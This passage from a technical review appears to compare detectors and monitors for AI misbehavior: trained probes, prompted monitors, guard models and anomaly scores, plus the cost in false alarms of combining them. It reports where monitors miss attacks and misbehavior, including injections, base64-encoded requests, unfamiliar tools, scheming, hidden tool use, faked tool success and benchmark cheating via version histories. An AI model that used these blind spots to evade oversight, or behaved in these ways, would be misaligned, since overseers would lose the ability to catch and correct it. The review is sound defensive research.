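When every tool in a trace is unfamiliar, all the tool counts are zero, so the tool part is the same for every such trace and only the behavior part affects their ranking. But the behavior part's weights were trained to complement the tool counts, and on their own they rank traces less well than the weights of the behavior-only detector.

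The fixed tool part of the score also causes false alarms. When the researchers held out a whole domain, such as banking, along with its tools, this part multiplied the estimated odds of an attack by five to seven for every trace. In the experiment with hidden names, the detector's false positive rate rose from 19% to 66%.

The sequence detector has a token for unknown tools, but no training trace contained it, so the detector's response to it was arbitrary. Its false positive rate rose from 4.5% to 74%. A simple remedy is to replace a random 20% of the tool names with the unknown token during training. With all tools known, the retrained detector had an AUROC of 0.943, slightly higher than before. With none known, its AUROC was 0.794 and its false positive rate never went above 7%.

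Unfamiliar tools can't fully explain the failure on AgentDojo, because the word-based and embedding detectors, which process a new tool's name like any other text, also scored at chance there. Holding out part of a benchmark is a poor substitute for testing on another one. The word-based detector scored at least 0.980 on every held-out AgentDrift domain, probably because the templates were similar across domains, but 0.520 on AgentDojo.

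A detector may need a new threshold in a new domain even if it still ranks traces well. The embedding detector's AUROC stayed above 0.90 in every held-out domain. But at its original threshold, its recall fell to 34.5% in banking, and its false positive rate rose from 0.1% to 10.6% in web tasks.

### Training on several agent benchmarks

Training on more benchmarks helps but doesn't remove the gap. Jiao and Anderson (2026), in *Agent Safety From Within*, trained detectors on six agent benchmarks together, then retrained them with each benchmark left out in turn. *ATBench* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the six, a set of 1,000 synthetic traces that involve nearly 2,000 tools. About half of the traces are unsafe.

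Jiao and Anderson's detector feeds the whole trace to an unmodified language model and classifies the model's activations. The table compares macro-F1 for the version that combines several layers of Qwen3-4B with macro-F1 for AgentDoG, a guard model built for agent traces and the strongest of the three guard models they tested.

| Test benchmark | Trained on all six | Test benchmark left out | AgentDoG |
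|---|---|---|---|
| R-Judge | 97.0 | 89.4 | 91.7 |
| TraceSafe | 86.5 | 48.3 | 43.3 |
| ATBench | 94.5 | 58.7 | 61.3 |
| ASSEBench | 89.8 | 84.3 | 79.4 |
| OpenAgentSafety | 72.7 | 57.3 | 49.3 |
| AgentDojo | 76.9 | 56.2 | 41.5 |
| Average | 86.2 | 65.7 | 61.1 |

The detector scored 20.5 points lower on average when its training data excluded the test benchmark, with drops ranging from 5.5 points on ASSEBench to 38.2 on TraceSafe. On four of the six benchmarks, this left it close to random guessing, which scores about 50 on balanced data. The detector still beat AgentDoG on average, though AgentDoG did better on R-Judge and ATBench.

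The results may be uneven partly because agent benchmarks contain different kinds of misbehavior. Jiao and Anderson distinguish harmful content, which is visible in a request or action, from unsafe tool use, which depends on how an action fits its context. For example, an agent asked to review an invoice might pay it. The recipient and amount may be correct, but the user never authorized the payment.

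One study of unsafe tool use compared pairs of traces with identical messages and actions, where one version left out some of the information in the description of the tool being called. The outputs of three guard models ranked the unsafe version as more unsafe no more often than chance. On pairs that differed in harmful content, the guards ranked more than 70% correctly. A direction in the guards' activations ranked up to 94% of the tool-use pairs correctly, so the guards contained information that their outputs didn't reflect.

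The directions for the two kinds of harm were almost perpendicular, and each worked less well on the other kind. A detector trained mainly on one kind of harm could miss the other. Low cosine similarity alone would be weak evidence for this, as with truth directions, but the transfer test also supports it. However, the tool-use pairs cover only missing information in tool descriptions, so they provide little evidence about other unsafe actions, such as unauthorized payments.

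Yang and colleagues tested whether training a monitor on easily collected misbehavior helps it catch kinds that are harder to collect. Their benchmark, AutoMonitor-Bench, has 3,010 samples of question answering, coding and reasoning, many much simpler than agent traces. Each bad response has a good counterpart. The samples cover safety and permission violations, sycophancy and bias, and specification gaming, in which a model exploits a loophole in the task or its grading instead of solving the problem.

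A small model, Qwen3-4B, was fine-tuned on up to 153,581 other samples. Training on insecure code cut its miss rate on insecure code from 59% to 0%, with a false alarm rate of 3%. But the same training raised its miss rate on specification gaming in code to 86%. After training on all the data, the model missed 70% of unseen specification gaming, while the original model missed 49%.

Some of that increase may come from the model flagging responses less readily in general, since training on all the data also lowered its overall false alarm rate. The study used yes/no verdicts rather than scores, so its results can't separate this from a loss of ability. Training on sycophancy data had the opposite effect, with the model missing little in almost every category but wrongly flagging 64% to 93% of the good responses.

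### Prompted monitors transfer better

AlignmentCheck, the prompted monitor described in the first section, needed no training on either of Abbasi and colleagues' benchmarks. Its AUROC on AgentDojo was 0.930 with Llama 3.3 70B and 0.934 with Claude Sonnet 5.5, far above that of every detector trained on AgentDrift. These results may be optimistic, because Meta had already evaluated the prompt on AgentDojo.

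On AgentDrift, AlignmentCheck scored 0.856 with Llama, slightly below the simple classifier that used behavior and tool counts. That score may be inflated, because the same model, Llama 3.3 70B, generated the AgentDrift traces. The prompted monitor did worse than most of the specialized detectors on AgentDrift, which they had been trained on, but much better than all of them on the other benchmark.

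AlignmentCheck probably succeeds partly because it doesn't receive the tools' outputs, so it can't be affected by the attack strings or the length of an e-mail. But it depends on the meaning of tool names, and hiding those names lowered its AUROC on AgentDrift to 0.765. It was also better at ignoring failed attacks, flagging 21% of them with Llama and 6% with Claude, while the word-based detector flagged 31% even after training on AgentDojo.

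A good ranking still produced too many alerts. Suppose 20 of 1,000 sessions are hijacked. At the rates measured on AgentDojo, AlignmentCheck with Llama would catch 18 of them but also flag about 170 harmless sessions, for a precision of 0.096. With Claude, it would catch about as many and flag only 37 harmless sessions, for a precision of 0.320. But on AgentDrift, which includes harmless runs designed to look suspicious, the Claude version flagged 31% of the runs without a hijack. At the rates measured there, its precision in this example would be 0.054. Even a team that uses a monitor without training it can't assume that a result from one benchmark will hold for its own traffic.

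ATBench allows a rough comparison between a prompted frontier model and a trained detector. GPT-5.4, the best model that Li and colleagues tested, caught 87.1% of the unsafe traces, and 68.5% of its alerts were correct, which works out to a macro-F1 of about 73. Jiao and Anderson's detector scored 94.5 when its training data included ATBench and 58.7 when it didn't. The prompted model's score fell between these two, although the test traces differed.

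A monitor's performance depends on both its underlying model and its training. On ATBench, the small general-purpose model Qwen3-4B scored an F1 of 11.9 on unsafe traces, while AgentDoG, a specialized version of the same model, scored 71.1. Llama Guard 4 scored 41.7, and Qwen3Guard scored 0.8 because it flagged almost nothing. Flagging every trace would score about 66, so even GPT-5.4's 76.7 is modest.

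In the 2025 tests mentioned in the first section, prompted frontier models outscored every specialized safeguard tested, but the tests used chatbot prompts rather than agent traces. Some of the safeguards caught no direct questions about malware or weapons of mass destruction, and one that recognized several sophisticated jailbreaks missed every request encoded in base64, a simple way of rewriting text as other characters. The comparison covered only a handful of safeguards and is a little unfair, because some were designed to detect jailbreaks rather than harmful questions. But the results fit the pattern on ATBench, where guard models built for chat did badly on a task outside their training.

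### How the question can make a monitor specialized

A monitor can be specialized even if nobody has trained it, because its prompt may ask about something that indicates misbehavior in only one kind of attack. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) demonstrates this with about 6,200 synthetic traces and 17 monitor configurations. The traces cover two threats. In a decomposition attack, the user splits a harmful task into steps that look innocent on their own. In an injection attack, a tool's output contains the harmful instruction.

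Two of the monitors read the entire conversation. One rates how malicious the requested tasks are taken together, and the other rates the agent's latest action. The table shows their AUROCs with Gemma 4 as the underlying model, along with those of two other monitors that judge the agent's actions.

| Monitor | Decomposition attacks | Injections |
|---|---|---|
| Whole conversation, asked about the requests | 0.960 | 0.521 |
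| Whole conversation, asked about the action | 0.952 | 0.985 |
| Current message only, asked about the action | 0.904 | 0.921 |
| One call extracts suspicious quotes, another judges them | 0.953 | 0.990 |

A team that had only decomposition attacks to test on would have chosen the question about requests, which is ahead by 0.008. On injections, that monitor is barely better than chance. The failure makes sense given how the benchmark's traces differ:

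| Trace | Does it contain a malicious request? | Does the agent do something harmful? |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless multi-step task | No | No |
| Completed decomposition attack | Yes | Yes |
| Injection that the agent obeys | Yes | Yes |
| Injection that the agent ignores | Yes | No |

In the first two rows, both questions have the same answer, so either one separates the harmful traces from the harmless ones. In the last two rows, a malicious request is always present, so a monitor asked about requests can answer correctly every time and still not distinguish harmful traces from harmless ones. The prompt contains the equivalent of a dataset shortcut, except that the developer introduced it rather than the training process.

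Even with a stronger model, a monitor asked about requests detects injections poorly. Across nine models, AUROC on injections ranged from 0.50 to 0.71 for the question about requests and from 0.81 to 0.99 for the question about actions. GPT-5.6 Luna scored 0.610 and 0.976. The comparison is imperfect because the monitor asked about requests gives a score after every message, while the other gives one only after the agent's messages. But both read the same text, and the gap appears in all nine models.

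Guard models are similarly limited by their training. Llama Guard 4's AUROC fell from 0.913 on the basic decomposition attacks to 0.803 on injections, and Qwen3Guard's fell from 0.897 to 0.634. Giving Llama Guard the benchmark's own policy raised its score on decomposition attacks by 0.015 but did not improve its score on injections.

Asking monitors about actions still leaves many false alarms. Pramod and colleagues allowed monitors to flag 10% of harmless traces. At that limit, the monitor that was asked about actions caught 99.7% of successful injections, but if 2% of sessions were attacked, only about 17% of its alerts would be real. For five of the six combinations of the three simplest Gemma monitors and the two threats, no threshold could meet a stricter limit of 2% of harmless traces, because too many of those traces received the highest score.

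Monitors also flagged agents that refused to do harm. The researchers replaced the agent's first harmful step in decomposition attacks with a refusal. A monitor prompted to judge requests flagged 82% to 99% of these traces on the nine models for which it had a usable threshold, often because it treated the refusal as evidence of a malicious task. A monitor prompted to judge actions almost never flagged a trace because of the refusal itself, but on most models it still flagged 28% to 48% of the traces because of earlier steps.

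Early flags also lowered the monitors' scores on completed attacks. Pramod and colleagues gave credit only when the first flag came between the agent's first harmful commitment and the execution of the overall goal. On decomposition attacks, the Gemma monitor that was asked about actions did this 43% of the time, and 21% when the researchers fixed its threshold in advance. Some early flags counted as errors because of how the labelling rules defined harm. Of 21 early flags that the researchers checked by hand, 18 were on preparatory steps, such as drafting a phishing e-mail, that the rules did not yet count as harmful.

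A single Gemma model wrote the agents' messages and simulated the tools in all of these traces, so the high scores on injections may not hold for real agents. This limitation matters less for comparing the two questions, since both monitors judged the same traces.

### No single prompt or model is best

The errors a prompted monitor makes depend on its underlying model. Yang and colleagues gave 22 models the same monitoring task and found miss rates from below 10% to about 70%. Models that missed less tended to raise more false alarms, with a correlation of −0.54 between the two rates. GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash missed relatively little but raised more false alarms than models that flagged less readily, such as Grok 4 Fast. But the correlation is only moderate, and some models were worse than others on both measures. The study mostly used models that cost less than $10 per million output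 tokens, so it doesn't show how well the most capable models would do.

The same monitor can also be too sensitive to one kind of misbehavior and not sensitive enough to another. Monitors caught safety violations most easily but raised many false alarms about them, while they often missed sycophancy and rarely raised false alarms about it. Requiring the monitor to quote evidence reduced misses on safety violations but sharply increased false alarms. The requirement did little for sycophancy, perhaps because biased reasoning may not contain any one sentence that proves the bias.

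More elaborate procedures don't help every model either. *No One Monitor Fits All* (2026) compares five monitoring strategies, including interrogation and debate, on five models and two types of agent task. GPT-5 did well when simply asked to judge the trace. Blind debate, in which the judge sees the debaters' arguments but not the trace, raised GPT-4o's AUROC by 0.31. GPT-4o-mini improved less than stronger models with every strategy.

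Blind debate had the best average, partly because extra information can make a judge perform worse. On tasks where agents cheated to get a higher reward, the agents' reasoning sometimes misled judges who read it. A team that upgrades the model behind its monitor may therefore need to choose the monitor's prompt and procedure again, using traces from its own agents.

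## Can anomaly detection catch misbehavior that no classifier was trained on?

The detectors in the previous sections all depend on someone's idea of misbehavior, given as labelled examples or a question in a prompt. An anomaly detector instead flags behavior that differs from what we have seen before. In principle, this is the most general design, because nobody has to predict what the next failure will look like. In practice, it misses misbehavior that looks ordinary and flags harmless behavior that looks new.

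### Two ways to measure how unusual a conversation is

Perplexity comes from the probability that a language model gives each token, based on the text before it. For *N* tokens with probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ,

perplexity = exp(−(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *N*).

If every token in a 100-token reply has a probability of 0.5, the perplexity is 2. If five tokens are very surprising, with a probability of 0.01 each, and the rest stay at 0.5, the perplexity rises only to 2.4. If half of the tokens are mildly surprising, with a probability of 0.1 each, it rises to 4.5. Perplexity is therefore better at detecting an odd style throughout a reply than a single odd sentence.

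If safe conversations have average activations μ and covariance matrix Σ, the Mahalanobis distance of a new conversation *x* is

*D*(*x*) = √((*x* − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*x* − μ)).

Suppose the activations have only two components. Across safe conversations, each has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.9, so they usually rise and fall together.

| Conversation | Activations | Ordinary distance | Mahalanobis distance |
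|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 2) | 2.8 | 2.1 |
| B | (2, −2) | 2.8 | 8.9 |

Conversations A and B are equally far from the average by ordinary distance, but B's anomaly score is four times as high because B breaks the usual pattern. A could still be a jailbreak and B a joke in an unfamiliar language.

### One model per product, or one for the whole factory

Researchers have compared specialized and general anomaly detectors for longer in factory inspection. Inspection systems train on pictures of undamaged products and flag pictures that differ. Until 2022, researchers usually trained a separate model for each product. *A Unified Model for Multi-class Anomaly Detection* (You, Cui and colleagues, 2022) tests how well detection works when one model covers all 15 kinds of object and surface in the MVTec-AD dataset. The table shows AUROC for three older methods and for UniAD, the method the paper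 proposes.

| Method | 15 separate models | One model for all 15 |
|---|---|---|
| CutPaste | 0.961 | 0.775 |
| PaDiM | 0.955 | 0.842 |
| DRAEM | 0.980 | 0.881 |
| UniAD | 0.966 | 0.965 |

Many such detectors, including DRAEM and UniAD, work by reconstruction. A network learns to reproduce normal pictures, and the detector measures how much each new picture differs from its reproduction. The network should reproduce a scratch poorly because it has never seen one. But when it has to reproduce pictures of 15 products, copying the input is easier than learning what each product looks like. A network that copies its input also reproduces the scratch. UniAD makes copying harder by adding noise to the input and by hiding each patch and its neighbors from the part of the network that reconstructs it.

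Newer systems have closed the gap between one model for all products and a separate model for each. *One Dinomaly2 Detect Them All* (Guo, Lu and colleagues, 2025) reports an AUROC of 0.998 on MVTec-AD for both setups, using the same model design. However, researchers usually calculate AUROC for each product and average the results, which hides differences in scale between products. For example, an intact cable can get a higher anomaly score than a cracked bottle. When Guo and colleagues ranked the pictures of all products together, as a single threshold would require, their model's AUROC fell to 0.989 and UniAD's to 0.911. *UnifiedAD* (2026) needs only one normal picture of each product and finds damaged areas more precisely than earlier methods that start from one picture.

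These detectors are general in a limited sense, because they all have normal examples of every product they inspect. A picture of any other product would be an anomaly, whether or not the product was damaged. People bring new kinds of requests to an AI assistant every day, and these could likewise be anomalies even when the assistant behaves well.

### No anomaly detector leads everywhere

*ADBench* (Han, Hu and colleagues, 2022) tested 30 anomaly detection algorithms on 57 datasets from fields such as medicine and finance. None of the 14 algorithms that use no labels was statistically better than the rest. Results depended on how well an algorithm's assumptions fit the anomalies. For example, a method that compares each case with its nearest neighbors was best at finding cases that differed from those neighbors, but it did poorly when the anomalies formed their own cluster. An anomaly detector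 can therefore be specialized too, because its definition of "unusual" fits some anomalies better than others.

Anomalies are also harder to find when they are repeated. When Han and colleagues repeated the anomalies in the data up to six times, the median AUROC of the algorithms trained without labels fell by 16%. A team that fits a detector to unfiltered traffic could have the same problem if an attacker sends one kind of attack many times.

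Labelling a few anomalies improves detection a lot. With 1% of the anomalies labelled, most methods that combine labelled and unlabelled data beat the best method without labels, while most ordinary classifiers needed about 10% to do so. In *Evaluating Anomaly Detectors for Simulated Highly Imbalanced Industrial Classification Problems* (2026), methods without labels did best with fewer than 20 faulty examples, and methods that use labels improved greatly at around 30 to 50. In both studies, the labelled anomalies resembled the ones in the test, so the results apply to misbehavior a team has already seen.

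A detector trained once can also work on new datasets. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards One-for-All Anomaly Detection for Tabular Data*, trained a single detector on seven datasets and tested it on 34 others. Different datasets, such as medical records and bank transactions, may have no columns in common, so the detector doesn't use the meaning of the columns and instead measures how far each case is from its 80 nearest normal neighbors. Its average AUROC was 0.835, compared with 0.818 for the best of nine methods trained separately on each dataset.

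The general detector's advantage is smaller on the 11 datasets from fields absent from training, where it averages 0.792 and the best separately trained method averages 0.786. On 24 of the 34 datasets, at least one of the nine methods beat the general detector, but a team would need labelled anomalies to find out which one. The general detector also needs normal examples from each new dataset, so a team can't use it on traffic nobody has checked.

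### When the network changes

Detectors of attacks on computer networks have often failed on new data. In *Assessing Generalisation Capability of Machine Learning Models for Intrusion Detection* (2026), a classifier was 95.1% accurate on one dataset of network traffic and 99.8% on another, but its accuracy dropped sharply when it was trained on one and tested on the other. *On Generalisability of Machine Learning-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2022) describes the same pattern in earlier work and notes that one earlier study had left out detectors that don't use labels. According to *Cross-Domain Generalization Failure in Lightweight Intrusion Detection Models for IIoT Networks* (2026), D'Hooge and colleagues tested such detectors on other datasets and found a substantial average drop in performance.

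One likely reason is that moving to another network changes the normal traffic as well as the attacks. *The Cross-evaluation of Machine Learning-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2022) separates the two by keeping a network's own normal traffic and adding attacks from other networks. False alarms stayed the same, but the classifiers missed most of the new attacks. Among the exceptions, one system detected botnet attacks (attacks by groups of hijacked computers) with an F1 of 82%, although it had never trained on them. Anomaly detection should be most useful for catching new attacks in a familiar setting. A new setting is harder because the detector's record of normal behavior is out of date.

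### Seven failures kept out of training

Released guard models may have been trained on the failures in a test, so Feng and colleagues trained their own guard model on a narrow dataset. They took prompts from HH-RLHF, a public dataset of conversations with an AI assistant, and had a language model write responses with different levels of harmful intent. Another model scored how harmful each response was, and the researchers used the scores to divide the conversations into safe and unsafe.

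Their benchmark, MOOD (short for Misalignment Out Of Distribution), tests detectors on seven kinds of failure that they kept out of this training set:

- Jailbreaks, such as a harmful request written in a simple cipher.
- Missing-tool deception, in which the assistant pretends to have a tool or hides the fact that one failed.
- Hidden tool use, such as secretly e-mailing the user's data to someone else.
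- Code with security holes.
- Scheming, in which the assistant's reasoning reveals a harmful aim and a plan to avoid detection.
- Extreme sycophancy.
- Controlling responses, which subtly push users toward harming themselves or their interests.

Feng and colleagues checked whether these failures were new by having a language model look for each one in samples of the training data. It usually found matches in less than 1% of conversations, and they attribute most matches to the model's mistakes. It found matches for controlling responses in 7.8% of conversations, so that failure may be less new than the others.

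Each detector's threshold was set to flag 1% of 2,160 familiar safe conversations, or about 22 of them. The table shows recall for a guard model built from Gemma 2 9B, alone and with anomaly scores added.

| Unseen failure | Guard model | With perplexity | With Mahalanobis distance | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 61.1% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| Missing-tool deception | 0.6% | 0.1% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
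| Hidden tool use | 2.8% | 0.1% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.1% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 45.7% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
| Sycophancy | 49.9% | 58.6% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
| Controlling responses | 82.7% | 88.1% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
| Published average | 38.8% | 43.1% | 44.8% | 45.7% |
| Average of these seven | 31.3% | 36.3% | 38.1% | 39.2% |

On the seven unseen failures, the two anomaly scores raise recall from 31.3% to 39.2%. Jailbreaks account for more than 40% of that gain, while recall on insecure code and missing-tool deception stays below 1%. The published averages are higher because they include an eighth test set, of familiar unsafe conversations, on which every version caught about 91%.

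In one example of missing-tool deception, a user asks for a gym playlist, the tool returns an error, and the assistant says the playlist is ready. Nearly every word would be normal after a successful request, so perplexity, which averages over the whole conversation, hardly changes. The result for insecure code is harder to explain, since code looks unlike ordinary conversation. Part of the reason may be that the detector adds its scores, so a strong "safe" score from a guard model can cancel out a high anomaly score.

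### Weighting the scores without unseen data

The combined score is

combined score = guard score + λ × anomaly score,

where λ sets the weight of the anomaly score. The weight matters because the scores have very different scales, with typical Mahalanobis distances between 50 and 100 and much smaller guard scores. To use both anomaly scores, Feng and colleagues normalize them and take their average.

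The researchers used familiar unsafe conversations to choose λ, the weight given to the anomaly score. Choosing it by its results on the seven failures would have invalidated the test. With λ at zero, the detector is just the guard model. As λ increases, unusual conversations rank higher, including harmless ones, so the threshold has to change to keep false alarms at 1%. Eventually, the detector starts to miss familiar unsafe conversations that the guard model caught. The researchers chose the largest λ that didn't lower recall on those conversations.

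The researchers may have used test results to choose the activations for the Mahalanobis distance. They compared six options and reported their recall on MOOD's test sets. The option they used, the guard model's activations at the last token, averaged 44.8%. The other five averaged between 39.3% and 40.6%, at most 1.8 points better than the guard model alone. If these results guided the choice, some of the gain comes from picking the option that scored best on the test sets.

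The gain also depends on the threshold and the model. At a stricter threshold, which flags 0.5% of familiar safe conversations, the perplexity and Mahalanobis scores add only 1.2 to 2.3 points to the published average. Feng and colleagues emphasize that a small guard model with anomaly scores can match one 20 times larger without them. This is true for Qwen2.5, where the small model averaged 36.7% and the large one 36.0%, but not for Gemma 2, where the smallest model with both scores averaged 34.8% and the largest without them averaged 40.4%.

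Training five guard models and taking the highest score didn't help. Together they averaged 37.1%, slightly less than a single guard model, because their scores were so similar. A model fine-tuned only to follow general instructions and then asked to rate each conversation did even worse, at 18.2%. It sometimes gave safe conversations very bad ratings, so the researchers had to set an extreme threshold. The model was small, so this result is weak evidence about how well prompted frontier models would do.

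### Six specialists against one pooled guard model

A team could also add more kinds of failure to the training data and hope that the guard model generalizes. Feng and colleagues tested this with both specialized and general detectors. They trained seven guard models, each on the original data plus one of the seven failure datasets. For each failure, they counted the conversations flagged by at least one of the six models trained on the other failures. They compared this union with a single guard model trained on the original data and all six of those datasets.

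The table shows recall for Gemma 2 9B, with the gain over the original guard model in parentheses.

| Unseen failure | Union of six guard models | One pooled guard model | Pooled minus union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 68.6% (+22.3) | 61.2% (+14.9) | −7.4 |
| Missing-tool deception | 28.4% (+27.8) | 30.7% (+30.1) | +2.3 |
| Hidden tool use | 23.5% (+20.7) | 40.7% (+37.9) | +17.2 |
| Insecure code | 0.4% (+0.4) | 1.9% (+1.9) | +1.5 |
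| Scheming | 58.4% (+21.3) | 81.6% (+44.5) | +23.2 |
| Sycophancy | 58.8% (+8.9) | 58.2% (+8.3) | −0.6 |
| Controlling responses | 90.7% (+8.0) | 88.5% (+5.8) | −2.2 |
| Average | 47.0% (+15.7) | 51.8% (+20.5) | +4.9 |

Comparing the pooled model only with the original one would not show whether diversity helps. The two kinds of tool deception are similar, for example, so a pooled model might catch one just because it trained on the other. The union of the six guard models also benefits from such similarities. The guard model trained on hidden tool use caught 28.4% of missing-tool deception by itself, and the other five added nothing. The six guard models together have access to the same data as the pooled model, but only the pooled model learns from all of it together. If it catches more than the union, it has learned something that the separate models did not.

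That happened clearly for scheming and hidden tool use, but not for the other failures. For scheming, the advantage appeared in all six models Feng and colleagues tested, from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. For hidden tool use, the pooled model did worse than the union on the two larger Qwen models. Averaged over the seven failures, the pooled model was ahead on four of the six models. Its lead was largest on Gemma 2 9B and below 2.5 points on the other three. But the comparison favors the union, because each of its guard models may flag its own 1% of safe conversations, and these false alarms add up, as the next section explains.

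On Gemma 2 9B, adding six other kinds of failure to the training data raised average recall on the unseen kind from 31.3% to 51.8%, while adding both anomaly scores raised it only to 39.2%. Collecting varied examples of misbehavior takes more work, though, and some of the larger gain may come from a dataset shortcut. The added datasets contain only failures, so a model could learn to associate tool calls themselves with failure.

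### Unusual is not the same as bad

The main objection to anomaly detection is that most new inputs are harmless. To test this objection, Feng and colleagues machine-translated 500 safe conversations into Swahili, a language almost absent from the training data. At the same thresholds as before, the guard model flagged none of them, but it flagged 10.9% with perplexity added and 98.4% with Mahalanobis distance added.

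Suppose 200 of a company's 10,000 safe conversations are in Swahili and the other 9,800 resemble the training data. The version with Mahalanobis distance would falsely flag about 98 of the familiar conversations and 197 of the 200 in Swahili. The Swahili conversations, 2% of the total, would triple the number of false alarms.

The researchers then added 20 safe Swahili conversations to the data that defines normal activations. The share of Swahili conversations flagged fell to 7.6%, and average recall on misbehavior stayed at 44.8%. Just 20 examples can have a large effect because Mahalanobis distance depends on how much the safe data varies in each direction. For example, if 10,000 safe conversations have a variance of 0.01 in some direction and Swahili conversations lie 10 units from their mean, the distance along that direction is 10/√0.01, or 100. Adding 20 Swahili conversations raises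 the variance to about 0.21 and cuts the distance to about 22.

This weakens the objection but doesn't remove it. Someone has to notice each new kind of harmless conversation, check that it is harmless and add examples, and users get false alarms in the meantime. Even after the correction, the detector flagged Swahili conversations almost eight times as often as familiar ones. The correction may also make harmful Swahili conversations look more normal, because the formula now penalizes variation in that direction less for every conversation. MOOD has no harmful Swahili conversations to test this on.

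Using several anomaly detectors may not help either, because they can all correctly flag something unusual that turns out not to be harmful. *What Streaming Anomaly Detection Finds (and Misses) in Industrial Time Series* (2026) describes a day in March 2007 when a high river flow followed by a peak spring tide created conditions that favor clogging. The detectors all flagged a problem, but no emergency shutdown followed, perhaps because staff had already stepped in. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* argues more generally that researchers should judge monitors for safety-critical neural networks by whether they stop wrong predictions, not by whether they recognize unusual inputs. MOOD partly meets this standard because it measures recall on misbehavior, but Swahili is its only test of inputs that are unusual but harmless.

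### Leaving the judgment to people

Another response to the objection is to use anomaly detection only to decide what people should look at. *Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) presents a tool that does this for AI agents. The tool looks for kinds of action that are more common in one group of runs than in others, instead of comparing each action with a fixed idea of normal behavior. For example, each group might be a different model's runs on the same benchmark.

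Hodoscope splits each run into single actions and has a language model summarize what each action does and why, leaving out details such as file names. It then turns the summaries into vectors and places them on a two-dimensional map, where similar actions are close together. For each group, it estimates how densely the actions fill each part of the map and calculates

difference = density in this group − average density in the other groups.

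Reviewers start with the actions where the difference is large and decide whether those actions are misbehavior. The tool also favors actions far from those already on the list, so that reviewers don't see the same thing repeatedly.

With this method, Zhong and colleagues discovered a flaw in Commit0, a benchmark in which agents must rewrite code that was removed from software projects. The projects' version histories still contained the original code, and a cluster of actions by the model MiniMax-M2.5 consisted of searches through those histories. After the maintainers removed the histories, the model's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%, and four other models lost about 12.5 points each. A prompted monitor could have missed these searches. When the researchers showed Claude Opus 4.6 a similar action from another benchmark, it labeled the action "a routine investigation step" until they gave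 it a report describing the loophole.

They also measured how many actions a reviewer would have to read before reaching the first clear case of cheating. The table shows averages for Commit0 and for two benchmarks with known forms of cheating.

| Order of review | Commit0 | ImpossibleBench | SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hodoscope | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Hodoscope without comparing groups | 1 | 62 | 4 |
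| Actions that fit the other groups' clusters worst | 4 | 20 | 87 |
| Random | 6 | 91 | 29 |

Hodoscope reduced the amount of reading by a factor of 6 to 23 compared with reading in random order. The method in the third row is closer to ordinary anomaly detection, and it did worse than random on SWE-bench. A single strange action is often a quirk, while a dense cluster of actions that other groups rarely take is more likely to be a strategy. The measured reduction assumes that the reviewer is already looking at the group that cheats, but in practice a reviewer would have to check each group in turn.

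The method needs a collection of runs to compare, so it can't replace a monitor that has to stop an agent mid-task. It also works less well when every group misbehaves equally often, and a failure that occurs in only one run may not form a visible cluster. Zhong and colleagues stress that a distinctive cluster may reflect a legitimate difference in strategy.

A team can use what reviewers find to improve its other detectors, but this can make a general monitor too specialized. Zhong and colleagues added six examples of cheating found with Hodoscope to a monitor's prompt and tested it on ImpossibleBench. When the monitor was GPT-4o-mini, a weak model, its AUROC rose from 0.619 to 0.684. When it was GPT-5.4-mini, a much stronger model, its AUROC fell from 0.967 to 0.926, and its recall at a 5% false positive rate fell from 86% to 58%. The researchers suggest that the examples may have led the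 stronger model to focus too much on those tricks and rely less on its own broader judgment.

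## How can specialized detectors be combined, and at what cost in false alarms?

A team with several specialized detectors needs one decision about each case. The simplest rule is to flag a case if any detector flags it, but then a false alarm from any one detector becomes a false alarm for the whole system. The team can instead average the scores, pick one detector for each case, build all the detectors on one shared network, or first run a detector that uses little compute and pass only doubtful cases to a stronger one.

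### Flagging on any alarm

Suppose a team runs 15 detectors, each with a false positive rate of 1%, and their false alarms are independent. A good case gets through only if all 15 let it pass, so the combined false positive rate is

1 − 0.99¹⁵ = 0.14.

Out of 9,900 good sessions, one detector would flag 99, and all 15 together would flag about 1,385. For the combined false-alarm rate to stay at 1%, each detector could flag only about 0.067% of good sessions.

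Such strict thresholds lower recall. Suppose each detector catches 80% of its own kind of misbehavior at a false positive rate of 1%, and the scores of good and bad cases follow normal distributions with the same spread. Lowering the false positive rate to 0.067% would reduce recall to 48%. A general monitor that catches 60% of misbehavior at a false positive rate of 1% would then do better, unless the specialized detectors often catch each other's cases.

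Real detectors' false alarms are rarely independent. Leong (2026) points out in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* that the combined rate always lies between the highest individual rate and the sum of all the rates. For 15 detectors with a 1% rate each, the combined rate ranges from 1%, if they all flag the same good cases, to 15%, if no two flag the same one. If half of each detector's false alarms are on cases that all 15 flag and the rest are independent, the combined rate is 7.7%. Dividing a total budget of 1% equally among the detectors keeps the combined rate within budget whatever the correlation, but it is stricter than necessary when their false alarms overlap.

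By the same limits, the union of the six guard models in the previous section could flag between 1% and 6% of familiar safe conversations.

Detectors that wrongly flag the same good cases may also catch the same bad ones, in which case adding more detectors helps little. In one of Leong's tests, the best single detector caught 46 of 49 attacks, the best pair caught 48, and adding a third detector caught no more.

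### Averaging the scores

Averaging scores suits detectors that look for the same thing, but it can hide a warning that only one specialist gives. If one of 15 specialists gives a case a score of 0.95 and the other 14 give it 0.02, the average is only 0.08. The scores also need calibrating, so that about 80% of the cases that any detector scores at 0.8 are bad.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) combined two detectors for information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. One was a probe on Claude Sonnet 4, and the other was a separate classifier fine-tuned from the smaller model Claude Haiku 4.5. The combined score was the average of their logits, which are the logarithms of the odds that an exchange is harmful. With every system set to refuse 0.1% of ordinary conversations, the pair missed fewer jailbreaks than either detector alone,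 and fewer than a pair of fine-tuned classifiers that needed more compute.

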